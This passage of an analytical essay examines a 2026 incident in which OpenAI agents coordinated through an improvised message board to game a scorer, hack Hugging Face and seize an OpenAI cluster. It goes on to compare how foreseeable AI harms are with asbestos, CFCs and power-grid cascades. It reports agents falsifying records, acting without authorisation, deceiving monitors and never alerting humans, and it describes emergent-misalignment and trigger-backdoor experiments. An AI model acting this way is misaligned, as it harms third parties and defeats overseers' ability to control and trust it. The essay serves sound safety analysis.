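But the agents probably did not join the attack on Hugging Face mainly to help the group. An AI model sorted the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned learning about the scorer, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting in detail. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer also cancelled its own, minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

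Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, after many failed attempts, a volunteer with technical help from about half a dozen others revealed the beginning of the exact command that ran the scorer. A group has an advantage because it can continue after a mistake that would end a lone agent's work. In another experiment, a volunteer took a step that might crash it, promised to report back, and never did. Over the next ten minutes, other agents posted warnings not to repeat the step.

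### Warnings from May to July

Agents had also left each other messages before July. On May 12, during training, an agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed, and others soon began leaving notes too. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using this earlier message board, as well as some internet access that the company had not allowed.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym and using an improvised message board, but said the run did not need to stop. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents brought down an internal software service. The next day, investigators found that an intruder had full control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and restarted the tests on July 7. By OpenAI's account, the executives leading the response still did not know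 about the message board or understand its importance.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether its own data was affected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not know its agents were the attackers. It found out because agents had meanwhile attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. An alert on July 19 prompted an investigation that led to Hugging Face a day later.

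Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company largely agrees. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response, and in a shorter account the same day that they "should have".

Michelson's memo also never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The June 27 advice is harder to excuse because the staff who gave it knew about the message board.

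### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and took no payment. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, so they did not investigate the notes in May or the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. Nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their account, and it removed some technical details. The investigators say that, apart from the gaps they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

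Three people could not read about 1,300 transcripts in six days, when many ran to millions of words or fragments of words, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time. It also often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading, so it may have made the group look more impressive than it was. They found no sign that the model had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own records.

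Outsiders have examined how the agents worked together, but most public information about what OpenAI's staff saw, and when, comes from OpenAI.

### The quarrel over "civilizations"

At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the two reports as the rise and fall of three secret AI civilizations. In his version, the agents that left notes during training formed the first, those that attacked Hugging Face the second, and those that took over part of OpenAI the third. He compared the agent that started the July message board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. He also wrote that agents were "giddy with excitement" and sacrificed themselves for the group.

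The essay spread widely, and Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* describes the strong criticism it drew. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that the essay's language could distract people from OpenAI's lax precautions. He also feared that some readers would decide the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini denied that the agents wanted anything. He told people to look at the financial incentives, since companies in a race neglect whatever slows them down, including security. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, makes a similar complaint and adds that commercial AI companies benefit from being called "labs" because the word makes them sound neutral. Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the essay a clever move that brought Patel enormous visibility.

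Patel replied that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words such as "intention" and "collaboration". He wrote that if he had met an alien species that behaved this way, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization.

Only some of his words are accurate. "Coordinate" and "assign" describe what the agents did, and it would be hard to explain why hundreds of them changed tasks on July 11 without using those words. "Giddy" is wrong because it describes a feeling, and a model trained on human writing can produce an excited sentence without feeling excited. "Sacrifice" is a borderline case. Some agents did give up a chance to pass after writing about what they would lose, but many had concluded that the chance was already close to zero. "Civilization" is too strong for a group that was active for less than a week.

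The charge that Patel distracted people from OpenAI's failures is less fair. He called its training sloppy and its scorer lazy, and he pointed out that no outsider had investigated the takeover of its research cluster, which he considers the most alarming part of the story.

Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an essay labelled as AI-assisted, describes a more general mistake, in which people see that a comparison fits in some respects and assume that the rest of it fits too. Rao notes that the agents did much the same when they read a paper that suggested a strict scorer and built an elaborate theory of what the scorer would punish and how to deceive it.

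### Whether anybody foresaw it

Commentators have read the incident as a new collective phenomenon, a normal accident, a management failure, or an event that people had long predicted. The last reading counts most against the view that AI's worst harms will be unforeseen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, wrote that the story would have seemed "too on the nose" as fiction. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. The insurance paper of December 2025 had described a similar accident, and OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem in May and June.

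Some informed people were still surprised. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the incident "an unprecedented event", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Shortly before the reports came out, Patel asked Greenblatt on his podcast whether an agent would really start a conspiracy to pass a test. He also doubted that agents with other tasks would join, and that none would report it. All of this had already happened, and the investigators found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a person, none of which did.

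By Taleb's criteria, the incident was not a black swan for most observers. Many people in AI safety had expected something like it. Its effects were also far from extreme, since Hugging Face lost a limited amount of data and OpenAI reports no harm to its customers' data. Staff noticed the warnings before the attack, so people did not discover them only in hindsight. Hindsight can still make a warning look clearer than it was, and how clear the June alert was at the time depends partly on how many other alerts staff were handling.

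The published predictions were too general for OpenAI to work out which of its internal services the agents would use to leave messages. But once the agents had left messages this way in May, the mechanism was foreseeable, and OpenAI still had about six weeks before the attack.

The view that people had long predicted the incident also has a weakness. According to Rao, Mowshowitz treats the agents' false theory about the scorer as a sign of sophisticated reasoning, because a well-designed test would have had such a scorer. If both accurate beliefs and reasonable mistakes confirm the prediction, it is hard to see what could count against it. The agents were also trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, whereas in many stories of AI takeover the AI invents its own goal. Cotra nevertheless feels that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, mainly because of its scale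 and the way the agents cooperated and deceived. Cotra is an experienced investigator, but there is no agreed way to measure how close an incident comes to a takeover.

### What the group added

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. Platformer quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as fearing that AI systems coordinate better than people and act much faster. If OpenAI and Clark are right, the incident is strong evidence for the view that networks of agents fail in ways no single agent does.

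Several facts support that view. After one agent confirmed a first way into Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. Messages also changed individual agents' behaviour. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company, and paused. It continued after another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A developer who had tested the agent that paused on its own might have recorded only the refusal.

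Agents could also restrain one another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea. A few agents refused to join the attack.

Other facts fit the view less well. Each of the two pricing programs on Amazon was working as designed, but many of OpenAI's agents were already trying to cheat before they found the message board. On May 8, four days before the first note, an agent in training tried on its own to get around its restrictions. Individual agents also made some of the most important discoveries in July, and one agent found both working Hugging Face passwords and the first way in.

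The 90 percent figure also does not prove that messages changed the agents' decisions. Nearly all of the agents were copies of the same model, so they might have made the same choice if each had learned of the opportunity separately. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by running the same tasks with the same model, with and without a message board. Without such a comparison, the investigators' judgment is the basis for the claim that the group achieved more than a single agent could have.

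The agents were also less formidable as a group than Clark's remark suggests. They got in one another's way, and some 1,200 of them worked for days on a false theory that none managed to correct. This failure of coordination also supports the view about networks in a way that the attack itself does not. An agent that found the codes alone might have made the same mistake about the scorer, but on the board other agents treated the mistake as established fact and organised large projects around it.

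### A normal accident or a badly run company

The third view, that AI accidents are ordinary, can be read in two ways, which differ on what is to blame. OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", a combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between agents. This explanation sounds like Perrow's theory, and the tests did have interactive complexity, since nobody at OpenAI had planned for this combination.

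Tight coupling describes only the last stage. Once the agents could run commands on a Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain control across several of the company's clusters, and nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening. But the whole sequence lasted more than two months, and OpenAI paused some tests in early July to make repairs, a break that the operators at Three Mile Island did not have. The word "rare" is also hard to accept, since perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible and agents had been leaving messages since May.

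The management-failure reading therefore fits the earlier stages better. In Rao's summary, the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that OpenAI put unusually persistent agents into poorly isolated systems with reduced safeguards and failed to watch them properly. The company had software that could read agents' reasoning and flag trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later experiments, the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them.

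These results support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that known controls would have been enough. But they make OpenAI's monitoring look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI had improved it after learning what to look for, and it may miss a different kind of accident.

Bad management at one company cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. Catalini's argument about the race between companies could account for these incidents, since the companies all face similar pressure. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) predicts some opposing pressure from customers, who will not want agents that decide for themselves to hack a company. But customers could not have refused the experimental model that led the attack, because OpenAI never intended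 to sell it.

The agents' behavior after the repairs of July 5 and 6 is the hardest fact to reconcile with the ordinary-accident view. OpenAI closed the known weakness, erased the messages and restarted the tests, much as an engineer replaces a faulty valve and restarts a plant. About a day later, agents were again leaving one another messages, by a different route.

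## Whether AI harms are harder to foresee than earlier technological harms

In July 2026, OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents would leave one another messages again, but it probably could not have foreseen where they would leave them. Whether that counts as foresight depends on how much a prediction has to get right, and people who argue about black swans seldom agree on this before they start.

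A prediction of harm can cover its type, mechanism, date or size. Seismologists expect a destructive earthquake near San Francisco. They know the mechanism, a sudden slip of rock where two plates of the Earth's crust grind past each other, and they can put rough limits on the size. They can't say whether it will come next year or in 40 years. They know enough for builders to choose stronger frames and for the city to store water, but people would need to know the date to leave in time.

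Kolt counts COVID-19 as a black swan, while Taleb has called it a white swan. Both labels are defensible because they concern different parts of the prediction. Virologists had warned for years that a coronavirus could pass from animals to people and spread around the world, but nobody had predicted that it would happen in late 2019 or how many people it would kill.

The word "unprecedented" causes similar confusion, because an event can be the first of its kind even if many people expected it, as with the first Moon landing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. An AI-written entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, uses the word to describe the July attack.

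### Asbestos and CFCs

The European Environment Agency published its study *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* in 2001 and added a second volume in 2013. The first volume covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, benzene and overfishing. In most cases across the two volumes, somebody gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. In some, people also ignored what the agency calls "loud and late" warnings.

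Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers and described its sharp, glass-like particles. Britain banned the last common type of asbestos in 1999, about 40 years after doctors learned that the dust causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. The deaths run to hundreds of thousands, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Deane did not foresee the cancer or the number of deaths, but she identified the kind of harm and part of the mechanism, which was enough to act on at the time.

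Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a much better example of a surprise. Chemists developed these gases in 1928 to replace the poisonous or flammable ones in refrigerators, and CFCs were safer for people in the same room. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and free chlorine that destroys ozone. Even then, scientists expected a gradual loss of ozone because their models left out reactions on the surfaces of polar ice clouds. In 1985, British researchers reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent.

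The first of the European Environment Agency's 12 lessons is to respond to ignorance as well as to known risks. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales*, a critical review, points out that almost every invention has had unforeseen consequences, some of them good, such as the later medical uses of aspirin. Surprises are indeed common and often harmless, so an accurate comparison between AI and earlier technologies would have to count the harmless ones too.

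### How often warnings prove false

The 2001 volume's editors also looked for false alarms and asked industry representatives for examples, but found none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched more thoroughly, reviewing the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, then checked each against reviews by international bodies, or by national agencies and journals where no international review existed.

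A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had imposed measures against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third, the danger was real, as with acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. In another third, such as the effects of long-term mobile phone use, the evidence was still uncertain. The rest were mainly alarms that governments had not acted on, or cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks.

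Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Their study is careful, but it measures how often governments regulate needlessly, not how often predictions fail. It leaves out the false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. The 88 cases also came largely from a few authors who oppose regulation. Nobody knows how many warnings those authors left out, so "four in 88" can't be used as the error rate of warnings in general.

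One of the four was unusually specific. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. American health officials expected an epidemic the following season, because new strains had typically appeared at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next. Some scientists also thought that major epidemics came every 11 years, because of outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines, and 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, but the vaccinations led to some deaths.

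The officials had specified the kind of harm, how it would happen, when it would happen and how large it might be, and experts broadly agreed with them. If the epidemic had come, historians would probably cite the meeting where they made the decision as a model of foresight.

### A danger that physicists ruled out

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of an atomic bomb setting fire to the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that it would not, and American scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946).

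If a bomb heats a region of air enough, nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. The reaction can spread if the region gains energy this way faster than it loses energy as radiation. The three physicists assumed that nitrogen reacts more readily than they thought likely, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The losses came closest to the gains at a temperature far higher than any bomb then planned could produce in the air, where they were about 1.6 times the gains. The physicists nevertheless recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

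Such a calculation is possible when there is one loss to rule out and the laws of physics limit what can cause it. But it can be wrong if it leaves out a reaction that matters. When American physicists tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, they knew the date, the place and the kind of event. The explosion was still about two and a half times as powerful as they expected, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

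Estimates for reactors were even vaguer. According to Hansen and Tickner, the 1975 Rasmussen report put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. With about 70 American reactors operating, that meant one accident every 3.5 to 350 years. The estimate also ignored human error. When the accident happened four years later, experts had foreseen that kind of accident but had almost no idea when one would occur.

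AI developers have nothing like the nitrogen calculation and have to rely on experiments, one of which produced one of the field's biggest surprises.

### An experiment that surprised AI researchers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding the researchers first published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that included a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 percent of the time.

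The fine-tuned model also changed in ways unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave people, praised the Nazis or gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. Across eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate on the selected questions rose to about 50 percent. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

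The researchers trained other copies of the model to find the cause. A copy trained on secure code behaved well. A copy trained on the same insecure code also mostly behaved well when the users in the training conversations had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class on computer security. This suggests that the cause was the apparent intent to deceive the user. Other narrow training sets had the same effect as the original insecure code, including bad medical advice and lists of numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

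The discovery was partly an accident. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that his group had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. When a model trained on insecure code gave itself a low score for alignment, Jan Betley became curious and began asking it unrelated questions. Before publishing, the group asked AI researchers, including safety specialists, what such an experiment would show, and the researchers did not predict the result. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called this "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that implied the result.

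The survey is too small to show how rare such foresight was, but it is better evidence than most claims about surprise because the researchers answered before they knew the result. Although they had long worried that training might give a model tendencies its developers didn't intend, they didn't foresee that learning a narrow bad behaviour could change how a model behaves in general.

Evans now has a plausible explanation. A model such as ChatGPT plays the part of a helpful assistant, and its earlier training contains many examples of people who are bad in general but few of people who are kind except when they write Python code, so the first sort of character may be easier to learn. This sounds almost obvious, as Taleb would expect of an explanation made after the fact. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, have since found that a model's internal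 activity before the extra training can help predict its scores on particular questions afterwards, but they already knew what to look for.

Knowing the mechanism doesn't tell developers where the problem will show up. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, describes an experiment in which Evans's group trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained poison. The model usually seemed normal but gave malicious answers when a question mentioned the sea. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo. A developer running the usual safety tests would have had little reason to include questions about the sea.

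The comparison with CFCs is partly encouraging. Evans thinks researchers might have found the effect in the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. His group found it in November 2024, a delay of about two years, compared with 46 years for the danger of CFCs. They also found it through an experiment rather than by counting victims. Anthropic has since reproduced it with training much closer to its normal methods, and the resulting model tried to sabotage safety research.

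### The agent incidents of 2026

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. The company rated two of the last four as "critical" and did not discover or disclose them until months later. The six it published in September all came from training or evaluation. They included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

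Researchers had already described much of this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed systems that find unintended ways to score well. In 2024, Apollo Research, a safety group, reported tests in which several models disabled the software meant to oversee them, and some then lied about it.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Unauthorised access by an agent was already a familiar kind of harm, but the government had no chance to prepare for this case because the people who could have told it about the breach either didn't know of it or didn't report it.

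A month later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. This method also had a precedent. In 2022, fake accounts pressured the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, to accept a new helper, who later planted a back door. A security engineer could have described the mechanism in detail beforehand, but perhaps could not have predicted that a model would use it during a test.

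OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes another case, in which several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases, although OpenAI had warned of the risk beforehand.

The class "an agent does something its owner did not authorise" is so broad that almost any incident fits it, so a fit is weak evidence that researchers foresaw the incident. More specific predictions were less accurate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) correctly expected incidents to become more common, but its examples were agents that leak private information or make unauthorised purchases because an attacker has hidden instructions in something they read. No outside attacker seems to have been involved in the Medicare and Mythos cases.

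A company can even be less forthcoming about a harm because it has seen similar ones before. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, which the wiki's owners presumably had not expected. OpenAI did not disclose the incident at first. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes a statement in which the company explained that it had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment it had already shared.

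### A forecast of outages

In August 2026, Lorin Hochstein, who works on software reliability, made a testable prediction in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on his blog, Surfing Complexity. He expects some companies to let AI agents respond first when their systems fail, which will require giving the agents permission to make changes without asking. He predicts that the agents will solve many problems but eventually face a fault too complicated for them, and that they will make it worse by trying to repair it before any person becomes involved. Engineers will then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents are still making more.

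Hochstein names a class of harm and describes its mechanism in detail, but does not predict when the harm will occur or how large it will be. The same mechanism has caused harm without AI. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update, and its engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly.

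Three months after Hochstein's post, a series of outages hit American airlines, banks and office software. In *Trust, but prepare*, a column for Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) think the most likely explanation is a first wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI, though the causes they list are more mixed. The government attributed the nationwide grounding of flights on November 13 to work replacing old copper wires with fibre. Banking executives and National Security Agency officials told lawmakers that some failures came from hurried repairs to flaws AI had found. Criminals were also attacking vulnerable systems, including supermarket refrigerators in Europe.

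None of these causes is the one Hochstein described. The November outages fit his statement that strange failures were coming, but they neither confirm nor refute his prediction, which was about agents that make a failure worse while trying to repair it.

VandeHei and Allen also write that nobody had "protect the fridges" on their list of security tasks. Security researchers have warned for years about internet-connected household and industrial devices, but a supermarket manager could hardly have worked out from these general warnings that the refrigerators would be the next target.

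### Why past warnings look clearer than they were

In a 1975 study of hindsight bias, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, but varied which one, so most of them heard something false. They judged the outcome they had been given to be more likely than did people who were told nothing. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still couldn't set it aside.

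According to edie, contributors to the 2001 volume of *Late Lessons* were told to judge each case by the "spirit of the times" and not with modern hindsight. Fischhoff's results suggest that such instructions help less than one would hope.

Selection is a separate problem that would remain even if people had perfect memories. Suppose that experts issue 200 warnings and 10 of them come true. An investigator who starts from the 10 accidents will find a warning before each one and may conclude that the experts foresaw everything. An official who received all 200 warnings would find that 95 percent of them did not come true. Both findings are accurate, but only the official's shows how useful the warnings were.

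Records of AI incidents are selective too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from documents that Anthropic published about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that searches harder and publishes more will appear more often, so Anthropic's larger share doesn't mean that its agents behave worst. Companies also tend to build their monitoring software to catch misbehaviour they already know about. The incidents they find are therefore probably mostly of familiar kinds, which would make AI harms look more foreseeable than they are.

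### How AI compares

The historical evidence doesn't support a simple claim that AI harms are harder to foresee. CFCs were in use for decades before anyone identified the kind of harm they cause, while people have already named most of the broad dangers of AI, some long before the machines existed. But the mechanisms of AI harm do seem harder to predict. A chemist can often say which reactions to worry about, but the researchers in Evans's survey could not say how 6,000 programming examples would affect a model that many of them used every day.

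AI researchers have the advantage of quick experiments. Mesothelioma takes decades to appear, whereas a laboratory can train a model on bad examples and see the effect within days. But companies put new models into wide use within months, and results from an older model may not hold for the next. Britain had about a century to act on Deane's warning about asbestos and wasted it. AI developers may have very little time between learning how a harm could arise and facing it, so they could foresee it as well as Deane did and still be too late.

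### What a fair test would require

Checking later incidents against a dated list of AI dangers would, on its own, reward forecasters for listing every danger they can think of. They should also have to state how likely each danger is within a fixed period and describe its mechanism precisely enough that a stranger could tell whether it had occurred.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If one listed danger in 10 comes about, a forecaster who gives every danger a 90 percent chance averages 0.73, while one who gives every danger 10 percent averages 0.09. To do better than 0.09, a forecaster has to know something about which dangers will come about. Scoring forecasts of a danger's class, mechanism, date and size separately would keep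 a correct guess about one from passing as knowledge of the others.

The comparison with earlier technologies would also have to start from early warnings and check what followed. Historians could take every industrial dust that British factory inspectors complained about in 1898, not just asbestos, and find out how many proved deadly. For AI, researchers could repeat the survey by Evans's group on a large scale. They would describe many experiments whose results are not yet public, including dull ones, and ask specialists to predict each result. The graders should not know who made each prediction.

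A complete list of incidents would also help. According to Fortune (2026), American law did not require OpenAI to disclose the takeover of the German wiki. The EU's AI Act, however, requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. If regulators published these reports, the record would depend less on what companies choose to reveal.

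Warnings are hardest to evaluate when people act on them. Before the year 2000, companies spent heavily to repair computers that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on January 1. The repairs may have prevented a disaster, or there may never have been one to prevent. Engineers could have tested this by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system. AI researchers can do something similar by running a model again with a safeguard removed. But when the UK AI Security Institute reran its July scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how they would behave in a real case.

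## Whether AI systems are more likely to fail together than earlier networks

A society can survive many unforeseen failures if they come one at a time. If one hospital's AI assistant misreads a scan, a second doctor can check it, but there won't be enough doctors to do so if the assistants in every hospital misread the same kind of scan in the same week. Failures can coincide because they have a common cause, such as a shared flaw, or because one sets off another in a cascade. Engineers have calculated the odds of both for decades.

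### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose a company uses three models to catch dangerous actions by an AI agent. One reads the agent's reasoning, another approves its commands and a third reviews the finished work. Each misses 1 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three miss the same action is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

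In the 1970s, nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model to account for failures with a shared cause. Beta is the fraction of each safeguard's failures whose cause also disables all the others. If beta is a tenth, each safeguard's 1 percent chance of failure divides into 0.1 percent from shared causes and 0.9 percent from causes of its own. The probability that all three fail is then 0.001 + 0.009³, or almost exactly one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the first estimate, which treated the failures as independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

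A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change this result, but it would appear to cut the risk to one in 100 million if failures were assumed to be independent. A company that ignores shared causes can therefore spend a lot on safeguards that add little protection. Three copies of one model might well have a beta far above a tenth, since a text that causes an error in one copy may cause the same error in the others.

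The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every part. Reactor analysts now mostly use versions in which a shared cause can disable only some of the parts, such as two out of three, and they estimate the numbers from long records of equipment failures. There is no comparable record for AI safeguards, so the tenth in this example is only an illustration.

### Failures that cause more failures

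The size of a cascade depends on m, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One failure causes m others, those cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is 1 + m + m² + ... = 1/(1 − m), which is 2 when m is 0.5 and 100 when m is 0.99. If m is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until no parts are left to fail.

Most cascades are much smaller than the average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of random events, about half of all cascades at m = 0.99 stop after one or two failures. Rare, enormous cascades raise the average to 100 failures, which is one way a heavy tail can arise.

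*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) measured m for a real electricity grid, using 14 years of records from a large North American utility. Transmission lines had disconnected automatically 10,942 times in that period. The paper counted outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, and started a new generation within the cascade whenever more than a minute passed between outages. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84 percent ended in the first generation, and only 0.7 percent reached ten or more outages.

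Each outage directly caused an average of 0.28 further outages (m), so each initial outage led to a total of about 1.4, including itself. The value of m was 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in those with it. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) points out that when m is below 1, the outages in such a model always die out eventually. A city could still lose power before they do.

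The figure for bad weather is probably too high, because the method can mistake a common cause for a cascade. If a storm knocks down two lines half an hour apart, the method will treat the second outage as a result of the first, a problem Dobson and colleagues acknowledge. A common cause can also look like a cascade in the records of OpenAI's agents, most of which were copies of one model.

### A blackout, a market crash and a faulty update

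On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. CBC News' *Power Outage* (2003) called it the largest blackout in North American history. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) put the lost load at 61,800 megawatts. Parts of the United States went without power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

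The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, when its alarm software stopped working shortly after two in the afternoon and the operators did not notice. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines disconnected from a common cause, sagging into trees that the company had not trimmed. Their current moved to other lines, which overloaded in turn, and this cascade spread beyond Ohio shortly after 4:05. Within about eight minutes, most of the affected region was dark. The Task Force's final report listed poor tree trimming among the main causes, along with operators' poor understanding of the system and of its condition that day.

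In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, a cascade of trades briefly erased about $1 trillion of stock value. American regulators traced it partly to an investment company's program for selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts tied to the level of the stock market. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and then rapidly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, although few real buyers had appeared. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats the crash as a precedent for harmful interactions between AI agents.

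The outage of July 19, 2024 was almost purely a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers an update that made its program look for a 21st item in a list of 20. Because the program ran deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The failure did not spread from one computer to another, so separating them would not have helped. Releasing the update to a smaller group first would have caught the flaw.

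Anyone claiming that AI systems are unusually likely to fail together has to compare them with cases like these, none of which involved a language model. Tall trees and an alarm that didn't sound were nearly enough to cause the blackout.

### Whether different AI models share flaws

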